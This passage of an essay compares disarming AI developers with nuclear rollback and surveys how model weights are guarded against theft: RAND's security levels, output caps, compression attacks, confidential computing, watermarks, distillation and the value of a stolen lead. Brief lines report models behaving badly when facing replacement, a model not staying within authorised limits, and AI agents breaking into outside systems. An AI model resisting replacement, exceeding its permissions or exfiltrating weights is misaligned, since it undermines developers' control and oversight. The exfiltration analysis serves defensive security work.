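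Libya and Ukraine still make it harder to persuade the next government to disarm. A state that disarms has to give up its weapons first, then rely on promises that must last for decades under leaders who did not make them. South Africa relied less on such promises because it disarmed after the threat had faded. Stumpf concludes that outside pressure helps only up to a point, and that the regional conflict behind a weapons programme has to be resolved.

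For the same reason, an AI developer would be tempted to keep a secret copy of a model as insurance. The copy would be far cheaper to keep than a hidden bomb, because the developer would need only a drive and one person who knows where it is. A state that hides a warhead has to guard it, maintain it and keep its staff quiet for as long as it wants the weapon to work.

### Five things an AI developer could give up

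The closest AI equivalents of rollback are less like it than they first appear.

| Step | Nearest nuclear case | What the developer could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the weights | Ukraine's warheads | The same model |
| Deleting the weights | South Africa's bomb parts | A hidden copy |
| Surrendering chips | Libya's centrifuges | The model, and a few chips to run it |
| Withdrawing the model from use | Bombs in a locked vault | The same model |
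| Never training it | States that ended early weapons research | Chips, data and staff |

Handing over the weights can make the problem worse, because the developer keeps its own copies and the recipient becomes a second holder. When Ukraine sent a warhead to Russia, the number of holders did not rise. A developer may have good reasons to share its weights with another government, such as letting that government test the model or reassuring a rival that it will not fall behind, but sharing them does not disarm the developer.

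Deletion looks like a better match. The IAEA's standard for bomb parts is a useful test. Under it, parts count as destroyed only if restoring them would be no quicker or cheaper than making them again. A developer with a hidden copy could restore a model far faster and more cheaply than by retraining it, so by this standard a model is not destroyed while even one copy survives. Proofs of erasure cannot rule out a copy on another device.

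Chips are the best physical counterpart to warheads, because a developer loses the use of those it surrenders. On the earlier assumptions, a developer with 12,000 accelerators could run 30,000 agents. If it gave up 99 per cent of them, it would have 120 left, enough for 15 servers and about 300 agents. Its capacity would fall by the same proportion, as a nuclear state's would if it scrapped 99 per cent of its warheads. This would be real disarmament for uses such as a large research programme or a public service, but would make little difference to uses that need only one server.

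If other governments trusted a developer, it might keep its chips under inspection, as South Africa kept its uranium. Otherwise it might have to ship them abroad, as Libya did with its centrifuges. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so a developer could make the empty gesture of offering to surrender old chips it was about to replace. A state could not do the same with bomb-grade uranium, which hardly ages.

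### Withdrawal is not surrender

Companies already withdraw AI models from use or decide not to release them, but this is not disarmament, because they still have the weights and can study them, train them further or release them later. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. In internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Keeping the model from the public may well have been the right decision.

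Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that in some tests models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thought models might have interests of their own, and it wanted to be able to bring a retired model back.

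The promise is almost the opposite of rollback, but it preserves evidence, an advantage that South Africa's inspectors would have recognised. If somebody finds in 2030 that a model from 2025 had a dangerous ability, researchers can examine the model itself. If the developer had deleted the weights, they would have only records of old tests. But keeping the weights also leaves one more file that somebody could steal.

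Withdrawal is also quick to reverse, as when Anthropic restored Fable 5 less than three weeks after switching it off. Withdrawing a model is similar to taking warheads off missiles and locking them in a vault. Storing warheads this way can reduce the risk of a hasty or accidental launch, and governments may find it worth negotiating about, but the state still has the warheads.

### Never building the model

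A developer that never trains a dangerous model has no weights to hide. Kelley mentions states that researched nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s and dismantled those programmes before joining the NPT. Those states are a closer precedent for that choice than South Africa, which had built bombs before it disarmed.

Inspectors can also check this promise more easily. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that nuclear monitoring has long focused on the production of fissile material, because the final work on a weapon can take place in a small laboratory that outsiders are unlikely to notice. The same reasoning supports checks on AI training, because it needs a large data centre.

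The South African method might also work for AI. Inspectors could use a data centre's electricity bills and operating records to estimate how much computing it could have done, preferably before seeing what the developer declared. They could then compare their estimate with the declared training runs. As in South Africa, honest records of shutdowns and failed runs would help the developer as much as the inspectors.

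What the inspectors learned would be different, however. South Africa's pilot plant produced about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in all, by Albright's estimate. Even if every kilogram had been good enough for a bomb, that would have made no more than

990 ÷ 55 = 18 bombs

of South Africa's design. An estimate of past production therefore puts a limit on how many bombs might be hidden. An estimate of past computing limits how many large models a developer could have trained, but each of those could exist in any number of copies.

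Restraint of this kind can also be temporary. Allison and Herzog describe a strategy called hedging, in which a state legally builds up the technical ability to make a weapon but puts off deciding whether to make one. A developer with chips, data and experienced staff that chose not to train a model would be in a similar position. Other governments would know roughly how long it needed to train one, but would have to keep watching it.

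### The knowledge that nuclear disarmament leaves behind

Someone who thinks AI disarmament is feasible could reply that this comparison holds it to a stricter standard than nuclear disarmament. No nuclear state has forgotten how to make a bomb. South Africa kept its scientists and uranium, and sold some of its machine tools for commercial work. Nobody could prove that every drawing was gone. If governments accepted South Africa's case as disarmament, they should not reject an AI agreement because the developer's engineers remember how to train models or because an inspector cannot rule out a hidden copy.

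Stumpf put the cost of South Africa's programme at about $200 million or less over ten years. Without adjusting for inflation, that is about the low end of current estimates for training a leading AI model. He thought any reasonably advanced industrial country could build simple nuclear weapons. South Africa's disarmament worked even though it did not make a second programme impossible. It put the uranium where inspectors could count it, and without that stock a new programme would have to enrich uranium again.

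An honest developer could do something comparable by deleting every copy of a model and putting its chips under inspection. It would then keep only the knowledge of how to start again, like an honest state that had given up its nuclear material. It might be further from its old capability than South Africa was from a bomb in 1991, when the country still had enough highly enriched uranium for several. For honest parties, then, the reply removes most of the difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

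If a developer might cheat, deleting model weights gives much less assurance than dismantling a nuclear program, because a developer that keeps one file keeps the whole model. South Africa could have kept a drawing, but it couldn't have made a bomb from a drawing alone. Keeping enough uranium for one bomb would have meant hiding 55 kilograms, and the loss might have shown up in the records. Libya's weapon documents were as easy to copy as model weights, but inspectors could accept some doubt about them because Libya had no material to turn the design into a weapon.

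Knowledge also fades, unlike files. By the time the IAEA gave South Africa its broadest assurance in 2010, nobody there had made a bomb for about twenty years, and anyone starting a new programme would probably have had to relearn some of the work. But Allison and Herzog warn that AI models may soon supply some of this lost expertise, which would make controls on nuclear material even more important.

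## How well weights are protected, and what would protect them better

Because stolen weights are so hard to get back, much depends on how well developers guard them. Outsiders can judge this only roughly, because companies keep the details of their security private, partly to avoid helping thieves. The usual standard is a framework that RAND published in 2024, which describes how attackers might reach a model's weights and what a company would need to stop attackers of different strengths.

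### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND lists 38 routes of attack in nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer attacks: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. A fifth covers routes specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), physical access to buildings and machines, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people.

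Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A company might have excellent encryption and armed guards, but a thief who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server would still get the whole model.

The framework also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and defines a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers of defence |
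|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs; encryption where practical | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data that hardware enforces | 4 |
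| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except when serving customers | 8 |

The layers matter because any one defence may fail. If each has a one-in-ten chance of failing against a particular attacker, and they fail independently, then two layers will both fail in one attack in 100, four in one in 10,000, and eight in one in 100 million. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one administrator may run several of them, or they may all depend on the same faulty chip.

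In 2024 RAND thought SL5 could not yet be achieved, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. It also thought standard products and practices could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

### How RAND reached its scores

The researchers interviewed 32 experts (their conclusion section gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and six were government security specialists. The others were independent AI experts, security industry specialists and two experts on insider threats.

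The researchers listed an attack route if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said they knew of unpublished cases. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), based on the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. Most experts scored fewer than half of the routes. The researchers circulated draft scores, held workshops, and rejected any claim that a route was infeasible if known attacks contradicted it.

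The published scores are therefore a rough midpoint of opinion, not a calculated average. Eight routes got the lowest score for the three weaker classes of attacker but a higher one for at least one class of state attacker. This may be the most useful result, because a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

The experts mostly agreed about amateurs, criminals and ordinary hacking. They disagreed most about what the most capable states can do. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Their views also varied widely on spies, suppliers and physical break-ins.

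This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because the best operations stay secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public. A count of known attacks would then understate what states can do. But people who work in security also have professional reasons to take threats seriously. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the framework, co-founded the company now called Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, as Gekker and colleagues disclose.

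### What developers have promised

Anthropic's security promises have changed the most. Under the versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* before 2026, the company had to meet a matching security standard once a model crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of the higher standard, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its announcement, the company mentioned more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for sensitive access and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic did not promise in the policy that these would stop a state that had singled it out, or a sophisticated insider.

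Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not meet the required standard. Version 3.0 relies instead on a published roadmap of goals and regular risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps that structure.

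Anthropic's roadmap sets 1 July 2027 as the target date for a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements across the company's systems. Anthropic says it has to get many small things right because a system is only as secure as its weakest part. It also expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it, and by April 2026 it had started two research projects on more ambitious protections.

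The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewritten policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The same complaint applies to security goals that Anthropic sets, revises and marks as complete. Anthropic can reasonably reply that if RAND is right that no company can reach SL5 alone, it could not have kept a promise to do so, and that a goal with a target date is more believable, though weaker.

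The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept the older approach. A model rated High needs adequate security controls before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for its hacking ability. A month earlier, it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tightened controls. Applying the rules during development makes sense for weights because a thief can steal them before release.

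Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 versions recommend about SL2 for several dangerous abilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. They also say that one company's precautions achieve much less if other developers do not take them too, since a thief can steal a dangerous ability from whichever company guards it worst.

Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta would restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. It promises protection against hacking only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves it wide discretion. xAI went further in its own 2025 framework, claiming that its security could already stop theft by a motivated attacker not working for a state.

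### Claims and outside checks

The strongest of these public claims cover roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3. They give little information about the best state hackers, on whom RAND's experts could not agree.

Outsiders also have few ways to check the claims. Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy, published in 2026, has about one page on "notable security controls", according to its table of contents. The company redacts parts of its public roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, get the full version. The redactions are sensible, but they mean the public has to trust people connected with the company.

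Outside review could help without making the security details public. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for an external review of a risk report, and it has to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes. Such a review is a much stronger check if the reviewers can test the security themselves than if they only read what the company has written. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a programme of "world-class internal red-teaming" as completed on 6 October 2026, but employees ran it and it concerned misuse of the models.

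The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study wanted better methods for this kind of checking. They ranked auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-level security testing second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors, sells both auditing and security testing. RAND had the paper's reviewers look specifically for bias from such commercial interests, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

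### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. A company can face a civil penalty if it breaks its framework. The law does not specify how strong that protection must be, so a company with modest security can comply by describing it accurately and keeping to it.

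SB 53 also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The law would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model and quietly used it for research. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for regulating advanced AI that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was harmed.

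The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for the computers that hold them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

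The European deadline is much more useful than the Californian rule for limiting the damage from a theft, because it applies even if no one has been hurt. But it starts only when the company knows about the breach, and a company that keeps poor records may never find out.

### Questions from Congress

American legislators spent much of 2026 asking how secure model weights are. In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. The senators wrote that stolen weights, unlike a stolen blueprint, are a finished AI product. 盧 (2026) reported in *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* that they asked each company whether it was confident it could stop Chinese state-backed thieves, and what it would need if it was not. They wanted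 answers by 20 May.

The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of them had direct or indirect access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Their letters cited a former Google engineer convicted that year of stealing AI secrets. Nationality is a crude guide to who might steal, because governments do recruit their citizens abroad, but an intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an American. RAND's measures for SL3 limit what any employee can copy, regardless of nationality.

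*AI Next Steps Letter* (2026), from May, asks how companies should notify the government if China steals an advanced system's weights. In August the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) published further questions, including how hard it would be for China to steal companies' most powerful undisclosed models. Banks had co-written the April letters, so the companies' answers had apparently not satisfied him.

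On 30 September Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the House of Representatives and is the senior Democrat on its committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which now develops xAI's models. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights illegally, and for details of their defences. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the Reuters story, that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy had immediately responded to requests for comment.

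Khanna argued that a hostile group with stolen weights could endanger all of humanity, and that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in AI. The data he requested could be useful even to people who find those claims exaggerated, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts have failed. Full answers would show how often people try to steal weights and how far they get, though they could not include thefts the companies had failed to notice.

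### AI models as hackers and as guards

RAND's scores date from 2024, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. According to Fortune (2026), they now fully or partly automate work that used to take experts, such as scanning code for flaws and combining several flaws into one attack. Anthropic claims that its Mythos model can find and exploit flaws "in every major operating system" (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic sells the model, and some analysts told Fortune that such cautious, limited releases are partly marketing. Most agreed, however, that the danger was real even without Mythos.

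This blurs the lines between RAND's classes of attacker. RAND requires four layers of defence at SL4 partly because leading states have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. If a criminal group can use an AI model to find similar flaws, a company that still meets SL3 may no longer be safe from the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

Publicly known flaws are also a problem, because attackers can study a published fix and target computers that don't have it yet. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install fixes. If an attacker needs 30 days to build an attack, the company will have installed the fix in time. But if AI cuts that to two days, the company is exposed for 12 days after each important fix. Anthropic has tested how much language models can speed up this work. RAND already asked for faster updates at each of the first three levels, and faster attacks make that requirement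 more urgent.

Developers can use the same skill to defend themselves. They have their best model before anyone else does, and they can use it to search their own code and networks, which an outsider cannot see in full. Anthropic has also worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. AI may favour the defender in software if the company fixes the weaknesses the model finds. But better code will not stop an employee from taking a bribe, and 12 of RAND's 38 routes involve physical access or human agents.

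The models themselves could also become an insider threat. Alper notes that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into secure outside systems. An agent that writes code for its developer may work on computers close to the ones that hold the weights, so the developer has to restrict the agent's access as it would an employee's. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance and hardware protection of weights fourth.

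### Limiting the data that can leave

A cap on outgoing data uses the size of the weights against the thief. An unobstructed link can carry a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, but customers who read text need very little data. If a million customers each receive 1,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, the service sends

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 6 = 6 billion bytes,

or six gigabytes a day. If the company allowed no more than that, a terabyte would take 167 days to leave, even if the thief used the entire allowance and the customers got nothing.

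Images make this much harder. A million images a day at 1.5 megabytes each come to 1.5 terabytes, which is more than the whole model. One remedy is to generate the images on separate machines, so that the servers with the weights send out only text.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and little inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right about different services, since a cap suits a text chatbot far better than a video generator. SL4 calls for a limit built into hardware because an intruder who controls a server may be able to change its software settings.

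Compression weakens this defence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that it could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days.

A slow theft also helps the owner only if somebody is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which monitoring has the same chance *p* of catching the thief each day, so a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With a 5 per cent chance each day, a 100-day theft would almost always fail:

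0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

A five-day theft would escape the same monitoring 77 per cent of the time. If the chance of detection were only 0.1 per cent each day, as the researchers assumed, even the 100-day theft would succeed nine times out of ten. A company that installs a cap but seldom checks its logs therefore gains very little.

The researchers also tried two ways of making the weights themselves harder to steal, though neither is a substitute for the cap. First, they retrained a small model so that it would compress less well, which increased its compressed size by 3 to 10 per cent. A transfer that took ten days would then take eleven at most. The second method regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. They found that an attacker could undo this with little effort for a single layer,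 but recovering a whole model looked much harder.

### Tying the weights to particular chips

Confidential computing is meant to protect encrypted weights even while the owner is running the model. The chip first proves to a key server that it is genuine and is running approved software. The server sends the key only to approved chips, which decrypt the weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read.

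If this worked perfectly, it would give owners much of the control they have over a physical object. The file would still be easy to copy, but the extra copies would not run. The owner could also stop issuing keys to a data centre it no longer trusted, which would be close to a recall.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with frontier models. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues' experts still listed introducing it as a task for the field and ranked it fourth in importance.

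Confidential computing will have weaknesses even when it is ready. An employee with the power to approve software could approve a program that copies the weights. A skilled attacker with access to the machine might learn secrets from the signals it gives off, though RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how feasible such attacks are. The protection also has to cover every place where the model exists. Serving customers is the easiest case, because the software rarely changes. Researchers who retrain a model and study its internal workings need more flexible access, and a single unencrypted copy on their machines would let a thief avoid the protection everywhere else.

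A secure weight module would protect weights better. Banks already keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key on request but have no command for revealing it. RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI, with an interface designed for running models. It could accept a question and return an answer without sending out the weights, so a thief would have to steal the device and break it open.

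A security module for a frontier model would be hard to build because it would have to hold about a terabyte and keep pace with the fastest chips available, whereas a bank's module guards short keys. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked such a module eighth in importance and treated it as something engineers still have to design and build.

### Watermarks

A forensic watermark like the one in the leaked Mistral model can help the owner trace a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. If the owner gives every copy its own pattern, the pattern in a stolen model can show which data centre it was taken from and when.

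Brown and colleagues found watermarks the most promising of the three defences they tested. Their watermark stored 128 bits recording where and when the owner made each copy of the model. It took a tenth of a second to compute on one NVIDIA A100 chip, which is fast enough for a company to mark every copy. The researchers could still read the message without errors after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens.

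The test was fairly gentle, though. It covered one layer of one model, and elsewhere in the same paper the researchers retrain models on 50 million to a billion tokens. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark. The owner also cannot inspect a stolen model that the thief keeps on private computers.

Watermarks could still make theft less attractive to anyone who expects to use the model openly. But a government that wants to threaten retaliation has to know whom to blame, and even with a watermark, investigators have to find out who took the copy.

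### What better protection costs

Basic security is cheap compared with a frontier model, and RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. As well as spending money, a company at SL4 has to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, ban unauthorised devices, vet its investors and delay some actions so that a reviewer can check them. At SL5 it may have to leave an important service broken because plugging in a diagnostic device would be too risky. RAND also advises against having any back-up way to recover the keys at that level, so a company that lost them could lose the model as well.

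Security controls slow researchers down. If 500 researchers each lose half an hour a day to extra approvals, the company loses 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 full-time people. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. Better interfaces would reduce the conflict between security and research, because a researcher who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it loses less time than one who has no access at all.

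A company also bears the full cost of its precautions, although much of the benefit goes to the public. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth in importance because they could pay for measures that no single company could justify commercially. But RAND expects some of these measures to take years, because they involve redesigning data centres and developing new hardware. It advises companies that need a high level of security soon to start on those measures while still completing the lower levels.

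## How much a lead is worth when it can be stolen

One reason to pay for better security is to protect a lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. A lead in AI has three parts: the current model, the methods behind the next one, and the chips to train and run both. A thief who copies the weights gets only the current model. The leader still has its chips and most of its methods, so the damage depends largely on how quickly it can use them to get ahead again. (Whether states should race for a lead at all is a separate question.)

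### Methods and chips

Specialists call these methods algorithmic insights. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways to design a model, prepare its training data, refine it after the main training stage and run it more cheaply.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen insight gives what the researchers call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to each new model they train. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

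However, a thief needs chips, data and good engineers to use an insight. A criminal group could do little with a training recipe except sell it, while a rival laboratory could start using it the same week. The leader's methods may therefore be worth more to a major competitor than its weights.

A rough calculation shows how much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer whose methods are four months out of date therefore needs

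2^(4/8) ≈ 1.41

times as much computing to get the same result. If it has 50,000 chips, stealing the newer methods is worth about as much as buying 20,000 more. This is an average for the whole field, and single insights vary a great deal. Some stay valuable for years, but others last only weeks before somebody else discovers them or finds something better.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, but it can't stop an employee from explaining an idea to someone. Experts told the RAND researchers that even the attention mechanism, the idea central to today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The researchers list 44 routes of attack, six of them new since RAND's report on weights. The new ones include former employees, people who draw out secrets in conversation, and someone reading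 a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

Only 20 experts took part in the study, but their concern about people has some support. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Strong protection against such theft would be unpleasant to work under. The two highest levels of the RAND framework include isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

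A thief who examines stolen weights may also learn some of the methods that produced them. The file's structure reveals much of the architecture, for example, but is unlikely to show how the developer cleaned its data or which experiments failed.

Chips are the part of a lead most like fissile material, because a thief cannot copy them. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days it had to stop accepting new users because it was short of computing power, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A company that had stolen a model of similar size would have had the same problem.

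### A worked example of theft and recovery

The following example, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, is an illustration and not a forecast. Say that the leader gains 15 points a year and is 5 points ahead of its follower. The lead in time is then

5 ÷ 15 = ⅓ of a year, or four months.

The assumed growth is a little faster than the recent rise in scores, which was about 13 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 by June 2026.

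Now the follower steals the leader's best model, and the gap falls to zero. From then on the follower has to improve using its own methods and chips. If it gains 12 points a year, the leader pulls away by 3 points a year, and getting the old lead back takes

5 ÷ (15 − 12) ≈ 1.67 years, or 20 months.

| Follower's gain per year after the theft | Change in the gap per year | Time until the leader is 5 points ahead again |
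|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +5 | 12 months |
| 12 points | +3 | 20 months |
| 14 points | +1 | 5 years |
| 15 points | 0 | Never |
| 16 points | −1 | Never; the follower moves ahead |

The result depends heavily on the difference between two growth rates that nobody can measure precisely. An error of two points in the follower's rate changes the answer from 20 months to five years.

Even after 20 months, the leader has not made up the whole loss. Without the theft, its lead would have grown from 5 points to 10 over the same period.

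The leader may also lose another model before it has recovered from losing the first. If thefts happen at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average, the chance of getting through *t* years without one is e^(−0.5*t*), where e is about 2.718. For two years this gives

e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent.

The leader needs 20 months to regain its old lead, and its chance of avoiding another theft for that long is about 43 per cent, so another theft is more likely than not. The rate of 0.5 thefts a year is invented, and the public record is little help in choosing a better one, because it contains no confirmed theft of a frontier model.

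### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is the help a stolen model could give the follower's own research. AI agents already write code and run experiments at the leading laboratories. If a stolen model raised the follower's growth from 12 points a year to 14, recovery would take five years. The leader would still have the same model, so the theft would only cancel one of the leader's advantages. Running the agents would also take up chips that the follower could otherwise use for training, so a large laboratory with spare chips would gain the most.

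Other omissions make the example too pessimistic about the leader. A follower can improve quickly partly by imitating what has worked for others, but a thief that reaches the frontier has nobody left to imitate. Its growth might slow to 10 points a year, in which case the leader would recover in 12 months. The thief also needs time to get the stolen model working, and by then the leader may have finished training a better one.

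Thefts probably don't happen at a constant rate. A company that discovers a break-in will usually tighten its security, which makes the next theft less likely. But if nobody notices the intruder, the same route into the network may still be open when the next model is ready. The follower could then copy each new model as it appears. In that case the gap would never reopen, however slow the follower's own research was.

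Finally, the index measures how well a model performs, not how many copies of it someone can run. A leader with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many agents, even if the follower had the same model.

### How leads shrink without theft

In the example, the follower can catch up suddenly only through theft, but in practice leading models rarely stay far ahead for long. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are generally about four months behind the frontier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025, using data from other organisations.

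AISI has also run its own tests of hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

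AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI adds that the finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Evidence on that jump is mixed. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine to exploit. It beat GLM-5.2 but finished far behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But in a joint report that November, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cited an unnamed American developer, which had reported in September that a newer model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five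 months earlier.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and tests. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but five months is hardly different from six. Still, if the developer's report is right, Mythos Preview kept its advantage for only about five months, even though Anthropic had never put it on general sale and there is no known theft of its weights.

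A follower that would have caught up in five months anyway saves at most five months by stealing a model. The theft may still be very harmful if the follower uses those months for cyberattacks, but it changes the long-term competition less than one would expect from the price of a frontier training run.

A lead also earns less if customers are content with the second-best model. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its figures exclude everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

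### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is one way to catch up without breaking into a network. It has many legitimate uses. AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that developers commonly use it to create training data. Academics use it too, and AI companies mostly accept this if the researchers are not building a commercial rival.

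The dispute is about companies that do it secretly and on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all Chinese developers, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account,

which an ordinary heavy user could easily reach. If each answer was 1,000 words long, at six bytes a word, all 16 million would come to 96 gigabytes, less than a tenth of a one-terabyte model. A limit on outgoing data designed to protect weights would therefore do little against distillation, because the answers leave as normal customer traffic.

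On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He said the government had information showing this, and that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used similar servers in Thailand. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not publicly replied by the next day. The Chinese government had rejected earlier accusations of this kind.

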